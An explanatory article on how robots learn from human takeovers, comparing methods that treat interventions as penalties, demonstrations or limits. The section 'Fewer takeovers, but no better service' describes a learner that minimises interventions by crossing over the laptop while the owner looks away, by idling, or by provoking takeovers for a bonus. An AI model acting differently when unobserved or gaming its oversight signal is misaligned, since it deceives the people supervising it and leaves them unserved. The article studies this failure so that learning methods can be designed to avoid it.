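Reinforcement learning can handle some delay in the owner's reaction because it passes the penalty back to earlier steps. But if the arm does something harmless between the mistake and the reaction, that action is penalized too. Suppose she grabs the arm only after the cup has passed over the laptop and started down towards the table. The penalty then falls on lowering the cup. To learn that lowering the cup is harmless, the learner needs other runs in which it did so without first crossing the laptop.

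People are also inconsistent about when they react. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two robot operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second, and 13% of the second operator's differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Luo and colleagues' robot arm acted ten times a second for at most five seconds, so a 3.3-second error would move the penalty by 33 steps out of 50.

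Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, assume that the overseer tolerates small errors until their total over a recent window, for instance the last 30 steps, passes a threshold, which is higher when she is distracted. They ask her to rate how late each takeover was on a four-level scale, from lowest to highest: the learner had made only a minor mistake, a crash was coming within ten steps, a crash was imminent, or it was too late to prevent one. She can do this after all the data have been collected.

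The learner then compares pairs of driving segments. One that ended in a takeover should contain more total error than one that she let pass while she was at least as attentive. The learner looks for a cost for each action in each situation that fits these comparisons, using the noisily rational formula with two options:

P(segment 1 is worse than segment 2) = exp(C₁) ÷ (exp(C₁) + exp(C₂))

Here C is the sum of the costs in a segment. A harmless action that happened to precede a takeover also appears in segments that nobody interrupted, so its cost stays low. An early swerve that appears mainly in the bad segments gets a high cost, even if it came two seconds before the takeover. The final policy keeps these costs low everywhere and copies the overseer in situations where she had control.

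In a highway simulation with human overseers, 34% of this policy's runs ended in a crash or off the correct part of the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. This policy drove slightly more slowly. At a simulated intersection the gain was smaller, 40% against 45%, and the two policies completed the turn about equally often. When the researchers replaced the level of delay the overseer reported with the level they had asked her to aim for, the highway figure rose to 58%.

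Zhu and colleagues did not compare their method with RLIF, and their method combines penalties with copying, so the results don't show how much a method that used only penalties would gain. The highway task also took more than 2,200 takeovers, each with its own report, which few drivers or office workers would put up with.

### Fewer takeovers, but no better service

Even a perfectly timed penalty is the same −1 whether the owner objected to the route, the grip or the speed. The arm can only learn which it was by changing one thing at a time, and she has to take over again after each wrong guess. The −1 also has a fixed size, so an impatient nudge counts as much as a grab that saved the laptop.

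A more serious problem is that the learner may reduce takeovers in ways that don't help the owner. With the same rewards as before, suppose the owner who minds having coffee above her laptop never interrupts an arm that stays at the shelf, occasionally interrupts a good delivery, and sometimes looks away, which the arm's camera can detect.

| What the arm does | Chance that she intervenes | Average penalty score | Worth to her |
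|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the laptop while she watches | 90% | −0.90 | 0 |
| Goes around the laptop | 5% | −0.05 | 2 |
| Stays at the shelf | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Crosses the laptop while she looks away | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the penalty, staying at the shelf and crossing the laptop while she looks away tie for first, and going around, which she wants, comes third. This can happen without the arm intending to deceive her, because training favours whatever scores best. If she also prods an idle arm 20% of the time, staying at the shelf drops to −0.20 and going around beats it, but crossing while she looks away still scores 0. One remedy is to keep the arm from detecting where she is looking. If she watches half the time, crossing the laptop then averages −0.45, and going around scores best.

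In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) analyse the general problem of how much the policies that minimise interventions can differ in achieving what the person wants. If she intervenes whenever the learner departs from the single best action, only one policy is left, and the penalty is enough to identify it. If she intervenes only to prevent one particular disaster, many policies are left, some good and some bad. They prove that no fixed rule for choosing among the remaining policies is best for every possible goal. RLIF's rule amounts to having no goal, since it prefers the most varied behaviour among policies that avoid interventions.

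Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly with a simulated spacecraft that is supposed to land. The overseer intervenes only when the craft descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, which avoided interventions but meant it never landed. The researchers note that people may well behave like this overseer, reacting quickly when safety is at stake and relaxing the rest of the time. A learner trained by such a person is penalised only for dangerous behaviour, so it has no incentive to be useful.

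All their overseers were simulated, but Zhang and colleagues saw a similar decline with human operators. The operators chose when to intervene while simulated robots trained, and a program supplied the corrective movements. On a cabinet-opening task, RLIF with only the penalty performed about as well for the first 3,000 training steps as a version that also got a reward for success. Then it deteriorated rapidly, which the researchers attribute to its learning mainly to avoid interventions.

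### What researchers add to the penalty

Pronovost and colleagues keep the penalty but tie the learner to the policy it started with. At each step their method, called RIFT, scores

−(chance of an intervention) − ω × (difference from the starting policy)

where ω (omega) sets how strongly the starting policy holds the learner back. If that policy already knew roughly how to land, the learner changes what draws interventions and keeps the rest. RIFT landed the spacecraft, and it outperformed RLIF in several simulated tasks, most clearly when interventions carried little information. It also held up when the researchers delayed every intervention by a fixed number of steps, which made RLIF worse. But it depends on what the starting policy knows. When the researchers gave it one trained only to avoid interventions, which succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT hardly improved it.

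Zhang and colleagues add a reward of +10 for completing the task. To deal with inconsistent timing, their method, GAINS, estimates the range of total rewards that might follow an action, rather than just the average. It then tries the action whose worse outcomes look best, which favours actions that are unlikely to end in a takeover.

Zhang and colleagues compared GAINS with RLIF, which they gave the same success reward, and with HIL-SERL, which has no penalty for takeovers. HIL-SERL stores people's corrections both among its demonstrations and among the learner's own experience, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). On a long task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues report as an improvement of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL. On two easier tasks, a method that mostly imitates good corrections did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than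 the others. The corrections came from a reliable program, though, which helps any method that imitates them.

These results suggest that penalties are most useful on hard tasks, alongside some other source of information about the goal. But a success reward requires someone to define success, and one of RLIF's main advantages was that nobody had to. It also solves only half of the problem in the coffee example. With +10 for a delivered cup, going around the laptop scores higher than staying at the shelf (9.95 versus 0), but crossing the laptop while the owner looks away scores higher still (10). RIFT has the same gap, because its starting policy is the one that went over the laptop.

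Teegavarapu and colleagues use a bonus instead of a penalty. Their learner gets the bonus for the steps the person performs during a takeover, which encourages it to explore in the direction she showed. The danger is that it will learn to provoke takeovers to collect the bonus. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of value. The first includes only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first estimate for everything later, so the bonus doesn't raise the estimated value of the mistakes that led to the takeover. In simulation and on real robots, success rates were 10–50% higher than with the methods they compared it to. The bonus applies to what the person did and RLIF's penalty to what the robot did just before, so in principle a learner could use both.

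## What if a takeover is read as a demonstration?

A learner that treats takeovers as demonstrations copies what the owner does after she grabs the arm. Roboticists call this imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the learner trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings to predict the teacher's action in each situation. Takeovers became useful as training data because they help with a weakness of behavioural cloning.

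### Why a copying learner drifts

Suppose the owner guides the coffee arm along a good path twenty times and the arm learns to copy her. Working alone, it makes a small error that leaves the cup 3 cm closer to the laptop than in any recording. She never showed the arm what to do from there, so its next action is partly a guess and may take the cup further off course.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can grow. Suppose the task lasts T steps, a bad step costs at most 1, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the teacher visits. Then

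cost(learner) ≤ cost(teacher) + T² × ε

T appears twice because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. If the arm makes one mistake in a thousand steps, the extra cost can reach 10 on a task of 100 steps and 40 on a task of 200. This is a worst case, but in some tasks the cost does grow this way.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the teacher's own runs. It then performs the task itself, and the teacher gives the action she would have taken in every situation it reached. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains and runs again. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

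cost(learner) ≤ cost(teacher) + u × T × ε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the error rate of the best available policy across all the situations collected, including those the learner reached by mistake. The most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, if the teacher acts from then on, is u. If u is 5 and ε′ is one in a thousand, the middle term is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200, so doubling the length of the task only doubles the term.

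The improvement depends on u staying small, which Ross and colleagues expect when the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps. The owner can easily bring back a cup that has drifted 3 cm, but can't undo a coffee spill in the keyboard. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

### Letting the person choose the moment

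DAgger is demanding for a human teacher. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a robot acting 20 times a second would need 600 answers for a single 30-second run. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, add that people rely on feedback from whatever they are controlling. A driver whose steering affects the car only some of the time, or not at all, will steer differently from usual, and the learner will copy that.

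In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until a human judges that the car has left the "permitted set", the situations she considers safe. She takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and presses a button to return control. The learner adds her driving during these recoveries to its data and discards its own.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. They trained a first policy on 10,000 recorded actions, then refined it over five more rounds with behavioural cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers warn that they had too little driving data for firm conclusions. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in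 the later rounds, and they suspect that the sluggish feel of the shared steering had degraded the actions the human teacher supplied.

HG-DAgger also makes some use of the timing of takeovers. It records how uncertain the learner was at each one and uses this to estimate where the learner can drive safely. In simulation, runs that started inside the estimated safe region had 12 times fewer collisions per metre than runs that started outside it. The estimate treats takeovers as marking the limit of that region, but the driving policy learns only from the person's steering.

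### Giving some moments more weight

Mandlekar and colleagues object to discarding the robot's own actions, because a policy retrained only on the person's actions may behave quite differently from the one she was watching and so make new mistakes that nobody has corrected. They keep both kinds of data and draw half of every training batch from each. If the person controlled 10% of the steps, each of her steps counts nine times as much as one of the robot's.

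"Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation" gives extra weight to the steps a person controls during a takeover, because people tend to take over at bottlenecks, the parts of a task where only a precise sequence of movements works. In one task, the robot had to put a pod into a coffee machine, where a small error makes the pod hit the rim. Operators watched simulated arms in a web browser and took over by moving a smartphone. Policies trained on their takeovers outperformed policies trained on the same amount of ordinary demonstration data.

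Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, sort the data into four classes: full demonstrations, interventions, the robot's own actions, and the robot's actions just before an intervention. Their learner looks for the policy that maximises

the sum of w × log P(recorded action | situation)

where w is the weight of the class that the action belongs to. Interventions get a high weight. Actions from just before an intervention get a low one, since the person evidently thought that the robot was about to fail. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods.

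Like the penalty reading, the low weight reflects an assumption that the robot was probably doing something wrong when the person stepped in. But it is milder than RLIF's −1, because even a weight of zero only stops the learner from copying the action, while a penalty also pushes it toward a different one.

### What current robots gain from takeovers

By 2026, many robotics groups were training a policy on demonstrations or videos and then improving it with rounds of corrections. *EgoSteer* (2026) describes a system that controls robot hands and learns partly from videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint. *Recova* (2026) covers tasks such as stacking rings and drawing mahjong tiles, and *Pixel-UMI* (2026) includes folding a box and hanging up a jacket. All three report large gains:

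| System | Measure | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoSteer* | Average success rate | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| *Recova* | Average success rate | 23.8% | 77.5% |
| *Pixel-UMI* | Average progress through two tasks | 6.8% | 79.8% |

The *EgoSteer* corrections took only 8.3 hours to collect. On the mahjong task in *Recova*, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

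These before-and-after figures don't show that corrections are better than other data, because any extra data might have helped. Two other projects made that comparison. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) compares corrections with additional demonstrations for robot hands with many joints. With the same total number of episodes, policies that learned from corrections succeeded more often on the four tasks that allowed takeovers.

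*DreamVLA* (2026) reports a similar test on four simulated tasks, although the teacher was another trained policy and not a person. The learner started with 200 recorded runs and success rates of 0%, 51%, 59% and 0%. After 600 more runs of corrective data, the rates were 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%. When the researchers instead trained it on 800 ordinary runs, in which the teacher did everything right, the rates were 0%, 54%, 57% and 0%, so the extra ordinary runs made no difference on the two tasks the learner had been unable to do.

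A robot can also learn from a correction without simply copying it, and this may work better. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, which uses people's corrections in reinforcement learning with a reward for success. The paper compares it with HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, giving both methods the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. Across ten assembly and handling tasks, the HG-DAgger policies succeeded 54% of the time on average and the HIL-SERL policies 100%. The HG-DAgger policies succeeded 95% of the time at fitting a cable into a clip, but only 2% of the time at mounting a timing belt. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster on all ten tasks.

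Like RLIF, HIL-SERL can improve on a clumsy correction instead of copying it, but it still needed the takeovers. With them, it succeeded 100% of the time at inserting a memory card and assembling a car dashboard. Without them, and with about ten times as many demonstrations at the start, it inserted the card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard. But the researchers warn against long takeovers that end in success, because these make the learner overestimate the value of its situation. Presumably it counts the person's success as a result of its own policy.

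The robotics company Physical Intelligence also mixes corrections with trial and error. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. An action is labeled "positive" in the training data if it improves that forecast by enough, and "negative" otherwise. The model learns from both, and then runs with the label set to "positive". After this training, it completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and failed about half as often.

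People's corrections are an exception to this labelling and always count as positive, whatever the second network predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if human experts always provide good corrective actions. They seem to doubt that experts always do, since they also write that nobody can guarantee consistent corrections, and that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and don't improve subtler qualities such as speed.

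It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from takeovers. Each round of training on box assembly used 600 trials without interventions and 360 with them. Training on folding T-shirts and shorts used no corrections, and the number of garments folded per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds.

In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), corrections helped most where the initial policy was weakest, in making precise contact and recovering from errors during an insertion task. With copying and corrections, the robot succeeded in 57 of 60 trials across three tasks. Adding reinforcement learning left the success rate about the same, at 55 of 60 in one version, but successful trials took 30–48% less time.

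### The best action or only a better one

Amin and colleagues' label for corrections expresses a strong form of the demonstration reading, in which the correction is what the person wants and the learner should act the same way whenever it meets a similar situation. Behavioural cloning relies on the same assumption, because it makes the person's action more probable at the expense of every alternative. The weak form assumes only that the correction was better than what it replaced.

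The weak form is much more likely to be true of a hurried push, but an arm that relies on it needs another way to choose among the possible detours.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, take a position between the two. Their robot learns a reward function from three kinds of feedback: full demonstrations, corrections to part of a movement, and rankings of movements that the person has watched. A neural network gives each situation a score, and the score of a path, R, is the sum over the situations along it. For a correction, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

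loss = −log[exp R(c) ÷ (exp R(c) + exp R(r))] − average of log[exp R(c) ÷ (exp R(c) + exp R(c′))]

Here c is the corrected piece of the path and r is the piece it replaced. The robot generates several slightly bent copies of the correction, and c′ stands for each of these in turn. Each fraction is the noisily rational formula applied to two options. If the network gives the original piece 2 points and the correction 0, the first term is 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the first term falls to 0.13.

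The first term expresses the weak form, since it requires only that the correction be better than the original. The second requires the correction to be better than small variations of itself, which is the strong form applied only to movements close to the person's. If the owner accidentally tilted the cup by ten degrees, the robot learns from this term that ten degrees is better than eight or twelve. Mehta and Losey leave the second term out for rankings, because a person who prefers one path to another hasn't said that the preferred path is the best available.

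In a test with simulated people, a robot that received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings came closer to the desired behaviour than one that received six pieces of feedback of only one or two kinds. It did about as well as a robot that had a complete list of the relevant features in advance. In another simulation, when one or more features were missing from the list, the method outperformed two others that build the reward function from features, so it might help when an owner's reason is not on the robot's list. When the list was complete, it did no better than the other two and sometimes did worse.

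Fifteen people then each used four learning methods to teach a real robot arm one task, which was to carry a cup close to the table, to keep away from the person, or to scoop and pour. When the task was to keep away from the person, the combined method got significantly closer to the desired behaviour than all three others. On the other two tasks, it significantly outperformed two of the others, but not behavioural cloning. Participants rated the combined method the best learner of the four. The study can't show whether the strong or the weak form is better, because participants gave the cloning robot six full demonstrations and no corrections.

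### Extending one takeover to moments that never came

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) provides a sharper test of the two forms. Its starting point is that when a person takes over early, the learner never reaches the dangerous situations it was heading for, so the recordings have no examples of what to do in them.

Their program forecasts where a simulated car will go over the next ten steps, or one second, if it continues its current action, and displays the path as a row of dots. If the person sees a crash coming, she takes over. Suppose the car was going straight and she steers left. The learner assumes that she would prefer left to straight where the car is now and also at the next few forecast positions. It copies her actions at the positions where she really steered. At the forecast positions, it trains its policy to raise

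P(left is preferred) = p(left)^β ÷ (p(left)^β + p(straight)^β)

where p is the probability that the policy currently gives to each action and β is 0.1. This is the noisily rational formula again, with log p in place of the reward. The learner is following the strong form where she acted and the weak form where she didn't.

The designer must choose how many forecast positions to include. With too few, the learner gets no guidance about most of the dangerous situations, and with too many, it applies her steering in places where she would have done something else. If the coffee arm was heading across the laptop, a sideways push would be right just before the near edge, but on the far side it might send the cup into a lamp. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's shortfall that includes both sources of error. Four positions worked best in their driving experiments.

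They also trained versions of the learner with parts of the method removed, using a computer program as the overseer:

| Where the person steered | At the forecast positions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies her action | Ignores them | 42% |
| Copies her action | Copies her action there too | 36% |
| Doesn't copy her action | Prefers her action to its own | 4% |
| Copies her action | Prefers her action to its own | 81% |

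Four steps in this simulation last 0.4 seconds. Even over that time, the learner did slightly worse when it assumed that the correction was still the right action than when it ignored the forecast positions. Assuming only that the correction was better than the learner's own action nearly doubled the success rate. But this weaker assumption helped very little unless the learner also knew which action the person had rejected. When the researchers replaced that action with a random one, success fell to 38%.

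With a real person supervising, the full method reached 76% success after 10,000 steps, and she controlled 2,900 of them. The next best method reached 46% and needed her for 4,900 steps. Mandlekar and colleagues' weighting method reached 23%, and behavioural cloning from 20,000 steps of human driving never succeeded. All the results come from simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the overseer always knows and performs the best correction.

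### Why a rescue is a poor model of ordinary behaviour

Even a perfect correction may be a bad example of how to do the task. A takeover usually begins after something has gone wrong, and the person's first aim is to put it right. When the coffee arm is about to carry a full cup over its owner's keyboard, she jerks the cup sideways, which she would never do if the table were empty.

In principle, a policy can learn this correctly, because it ties each action to a situation. It would jerk the cup only at the edge of the keyboard, where that is correct. In practice, a neural network applies what it learns in one situation to others it represents as similar, and rescues may be most of its training data near the middle of the table. It may then swerve around a closed book, or carry the cup faster than anyone would like. HG-DAgger is especially prone to this because it adds only recoveries to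 its data and relies on the initial demonstrations for examples of normal driving.

*Pixel-UMI* gives some evidence that the rest of the run matters. Policies trained on whole corrected runs made 79.8% progress through their tasks after two rounds, compared with 69.8% for policies trained only on the intervention segments. Part of the difference may come from having more data. But a whole run also includes the mistake that made the takeover necessary, which is why Liu and colleagues give those moments less weight.

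The starting point matters just as much for a learner that infers a reward function. Suppose the arm adds up its closeness to the laptop along its path, and a full crossing would total 1.0. The total is 0.4 when the owner grabs the arm, and her way out brings it to 0.5. A good path from the shelf would have totalled 0.1. If the arm treats the whole run as her free choice, it will conclude that she doesn't much mind having coffee near her laptop, since she could have chosen 0.1 and accepted 0.5. If it counts only from the moment she took hold, she chose to add 0.1 when letting it continue would have added 0.6, which suggests she minds a great deal.

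Taking over earlier makes the correction look more like ordinary behaviour, but leaves the learner without examples of how to recover from serious trouble. The robot-hand system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* stores the robot's recent states so that, when a takeover comes late, the operator can start the correction from a state before the failure. The recording then contains less of the emergency.

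A rescue also reveals only some of the person's preferences. While the laptop is in danger, she won't care whether the arm moves smoothly or takes an efficient route, so her movement is poor evidence about either. The rescue doesn't show the arm how to avoid endangering the laptop, just as copying a safety driver's emergency braking doesn't teach a car to avoid the emergency.

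## What if it is read as a limit on acceptable behaviour?

People who supervise machines often don't mind exactly how a machine does its job, as long as it does it well enough. On the limit reading, the overseer's intervention marks the edge of what she considers good enough, and whatever she let pass beforehand falls within it. The learner can't infer from this which acceptable behaviour she would like best, so the coffee arm can't find out whether its owner would have preferred a smoother first stretch.

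### Sorting a run into good enough and bad

The method that follows this reading most closely is Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) and developed it further in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). The learner gives each action in each situation a score, Q, and always picks the action with the lowest score. Unlike a value, this score doesn't forecast future reward. It only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, B. After a run that ends in a takeover, the learner sorts the steps and tries to satisfy an inequality for each:

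| Part of the run | Inequality |
|---|---|
| The machine's steps until shortly before the takeover | Q(step) ≤ B |
| The machine's last steps before the takeover | Q(step) > B |
| The steps the person controlled | Q(her action) < Q(any other action in that situation) |

The inequality for the person's own steps relies on the demonstration reading, so EIL combines the two readings. The setting λ (lambda) determines how much weight is given to copying those steps.

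Suppose the coffee arm takes 30 steps before its owner grabs it, the designer counts the last five as bad, and B is 0. Steps 1 to 25 should then score 0 or less, and steps 26 to 30 more than 0. The learner adds up the size of every violation. A score of 0.4 at step 12 adds 0.4, and a score of −0.3 at step 28 adds 0.3. If the owner's sideways move scores 0.5 where carrying straight on would score 0.2, that adds 0.3. With λ at 1, the total loss is 1.0, and the learner adjusts its scores to reduce it. Once step 12 scores below 0, lowering it further does not reduce the loss from these limits, so they leave open what is best inside the region.

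As in DAgger, the learner adds each round's newly sorted steps to the earlier ones and refits its scores to the whole collection. Spencer and colleagues adapt DAgger's proof to show that at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

loss(policy) ≤ loss(best scores in hindsight) + regret

The left side measures the policy's loss in the situations its own actions lead to. The best scores in hindsight are the single set of scores that would have fitted all the collected data best. The regret term shrinks towards zero with more rounds.

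The proof also works for the limits alone, so a machine that receives only emergency stops can learn to stay inside the region even though it has nothing to copy. HG-DAgger, which learns only from the person's steps, has no such guarantee. Suppose a machine can turn left or right at the start, a left turn always leads to a takeover, and the person then shows it a second left turn. If the machine copies that second turn perfectly, it has no errors by HG-DAgger's measure, even if it always turns left at the start and the person always has to rescue it.

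### A small car learns a corner

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a car a tenth of normal size. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres by features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the distance from a planned route. The researchers counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, which is about three metres of driving. They chose 15 because the car planned that far ahead, so it had usually been heading for trouble for about that long. A human supervisor took over to prevent collisions and jerky driving. These were the results for a sharp right turn:

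| Driver | Human-controlled steps before collisions stopped | All steps before collisions stopped | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Still colliding after 1,680 | Still colliding after 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

On the real car, HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner than EIL, so EIL's extra inequalities didn't speed up learning, but they did make the driving smoother. HG-DAgger learned largely from abrupt rescues, and its car wove from side to side, whereas EIL also learned from the calm stretches when the supervisor didn't intervene. How far a learner can trust a lack of intervention is a separate problem. Both cars stayed much closer to obstacles than the human driver did. That is expected of a learner that aims only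 to be good enough, but HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor, did it too.

In simulation, EIL needed the fewest steps of any method. But the simulated overseer judged the car with the same kind of score that the learner used, so the learner was always able to learn a correct limit. Spencer and colleagues also varied how strict this overseer was. The car learned almost nothing from a very lenient overseer, which hardly ever intervened, while a very strict one did most of the driving, so the car seldom reached the situations it most needed to learn about.

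Consistent intervention also mattered. The human supervisor had trained to intervene at about the same level of danger every time. In a racing game, the supervisor was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then both stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a novice supervisor might have a similar effect. That seems likely, since Zhang and colleagues' operators were often inconsistent about when to step in.

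### Cutting away what she could want

A push can also narrow down what the person might want, which is different from limiting what the machine may do. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that a push points in a direction that improves the movement, however hard the push is. Each push therefore rules out the preferences under which it would have made the movement worse. Losey and colleagues' rule also uses the size of the push, so a hard push can send the robot past the path the person wanted.

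Suppose the coffee arm has to learn how much its owner minds two features, closeness to her laptop and closeness to her body. Each feature has a weight from 0 to 10, so every pair of weights is a point in a square with an area of 100. The arm starts with weights of (5, 5), the middle of the square, and plans a path between the laptop and the owner. Moving a centimetre from that path towards her would lower the laptop feature by one unit and raise the body feature by one unit. Because the weights are equal, these changes cancel out.

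She pushes the arm towards herself. That is an improvement only if she minds the laptop more, so the arm discards every pair of weights in which the laptop's isn't larger. This cuts the square along its diagonal, through the arm's current guess, and leaves a triangle with an area of 50. The next guess is the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside the triangle, about (6.7, 3.3).

The arm now passes closer to her, where reducing the laptop feature by one unit would add two units to the body feature. If she nudges the arm back, the laptop must matter to her less than twice as much as her body does, and the remaining area falls to 25.

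Guessing near the centre ensures that each cut removes at least 1/r of the possibilities, where r is the number of features, whichever way she pushes. That is half for two features, but only a fifth for five.

Seventeen people tried the method in two computer games, steering a robot arm around an obstacle and flying a drone through a gate. They corrected the robots with key presses. For comparison, they also tried a method that uses the size of each correction, measured here by how long they held the key.

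| Game | Success, direction only | Success, direction and size | Corrections, direction only | Corrections, direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 98% | 80% | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Drone | 94% | 82% | 3.3 | 12.2 |

The correction counts are averages over successful rounds. Holding a key is an awkward way to express force, so the gap might be smaller if people pushed a real arm by hand.

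The small number of corrections also doesn't mean the robots had learned what people wanted. The arm game had five features, so after four pushes the guarantee allows up to 41% of the original possibilities to remain. Many different weights would have taken the arm around the obstacle. Jin and colleagues likewise found that a robot's path usually settles before its weights do.

### Learning a safety limit from the same pushes

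*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a person's pushes to learn a limit on a robot's behaviour. The robot is given its task and has to learn which movements the person considers unsafe. The limit is expressed as a weighted sum of features that must stay below zero, and each push rules out some of the possible weights.

The method assumes that people push before the robot has left the safe region, since correcting a car after it has crashed is useless. If the robot does leave that region, the person presses an emergency stop instead. Each push therefore gives the learner two inequalities. The push must point towards a better combination of safety and progress, and the current plan must still be safe.

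By contrast, EIL counts the steps just before a takeover as bad. Which method is right depends on whether the owner grabs the arm because the cup is already too close to the laptop or because it soon will be. If she habitually acts early, EIL's limit will be too tight, and if she acts late, Xie and colleagues' method will treat a dangerous position as safe.

In a simulation of a pendulum with two unknown weights, the method found the limit within 17 corrections, the theoretical maximum, in each of ten runs. Then 15 people played two games in which they taught a simulated drone and a simulated robot arm to pass through narrow openings. They succeeded in 89% of trials in both games, averaging about 16 corrections per success. The same people also pushed a real arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink as it moved past. They succeeded in 84% of trials and needed about seven corrections.

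### The limit in the supervisor's head

Where a supervisor steps in may also depend on what she believes the machine can do. A robot's safe set is the set of situations from which it can still avoid an obstacle. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) propose that a supervisor imagines a safe set based on her own idea of how the robot moves. If she thinks it turns more slowly than it does, she will step in while it still has plenty of room.

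Their learner compares a library of possible safe sets, each based on a different turning rate. For every point where she intervened, it calculates how much clearance a robot with that turning rate could still have kept. It assumes that she aims to intervene at a fixed clearance, with some random error:

clearance at the intervention ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Here μ is the clearance she aims for and σ² is the variance of her errors. Suppose one turning rate implies clearances of 48, 50, 51 and 51 cm for four interventions, and another implies 20, 45, 60 and 75 cm. Both sets average 50 cm, but the first varies far less, so the learner infers that she has the first turning rate in mind.

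The robots then turn away at the edge of the set of states she imagines to be safe, even when they could safely go further. In a user study, this significantly reduced needless interventions compared with a standard safety controller (p = 0.0328). The robots needed less of the supervisor's attention because they adapted to her mistaken idea of them, but they did not correct that idea.

### Learning only when to block

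A program can also learn only the person's vetoes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a program to imitate a person's decisions to intervene, so that she wouldn't have to watch throughout training. They tested it on Atari games, where a person oversaw a reinforcement learning agent for four hours. When the catastrophes were simple, the program prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent failed because it forgot what it had learned about avoiding catastrophes.

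This success didn't extend to every kind of catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their system would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more challenging environments. If catastrophes take many forms, a person has to block many examples before a program can recognise the next one.

A machine that learns only limits also needs a goal from somewhere else. Without one, it may never finish the job, as with Pronovost and colleagues' spacecraft, which never landed. The goal was a route for Spencer and colleagues' car and a task for Xie and colleagues' robots.

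### When one push is a mistake

Jin and colleagues' cuts are permanent. Suppose the owner in the two-feature example minds coffee near her body twice as much as coffee near her laptop, with true weights of (3, 6), but is startled and first pulls the arm towards herself. The arm discards the half of the square that contains the true weights. Her later pushes all correctly send the arm away from her, and its guesses move closer to the diagonal but can never cross it. The arm ends up treating the laptop and her body as almost equally important, however often she corrects it.

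Both cutting methods can average several pushes before making a cut, which helps with occasional slips. But wrong cuts were still the main cause of failure in Xie and colleagues' user studies. One person sent the drone upwards by mistake at the start and could not correct it.

The problem also arises when people compare pairs of movements and choose the better one. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if the learner keeps only preferences that fit every answer, a single false answer permanently rules out the true ones. They instead collect answers in batches and assume that up to a certain share of each batch may be false. With a batch of ten and a share of 10%, the learner can keep a set of preferences that contradicts one answer.

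Suppose each push independently has a 5% chance of causing a wrong cut. After 14 pushes, the chance that strict cutting has kept the true preferences is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. Tolerating one error in the 14 raises this to 85%. But the learner then discards less after each push, and the designer has to guess how often people make mistakes. In experiments, the tolerant method did about as well as leading methods when all the answers were correct and much better when many were false. Those experiments used comparisons, though, and people grabbing a moving arm may make different mistakes.

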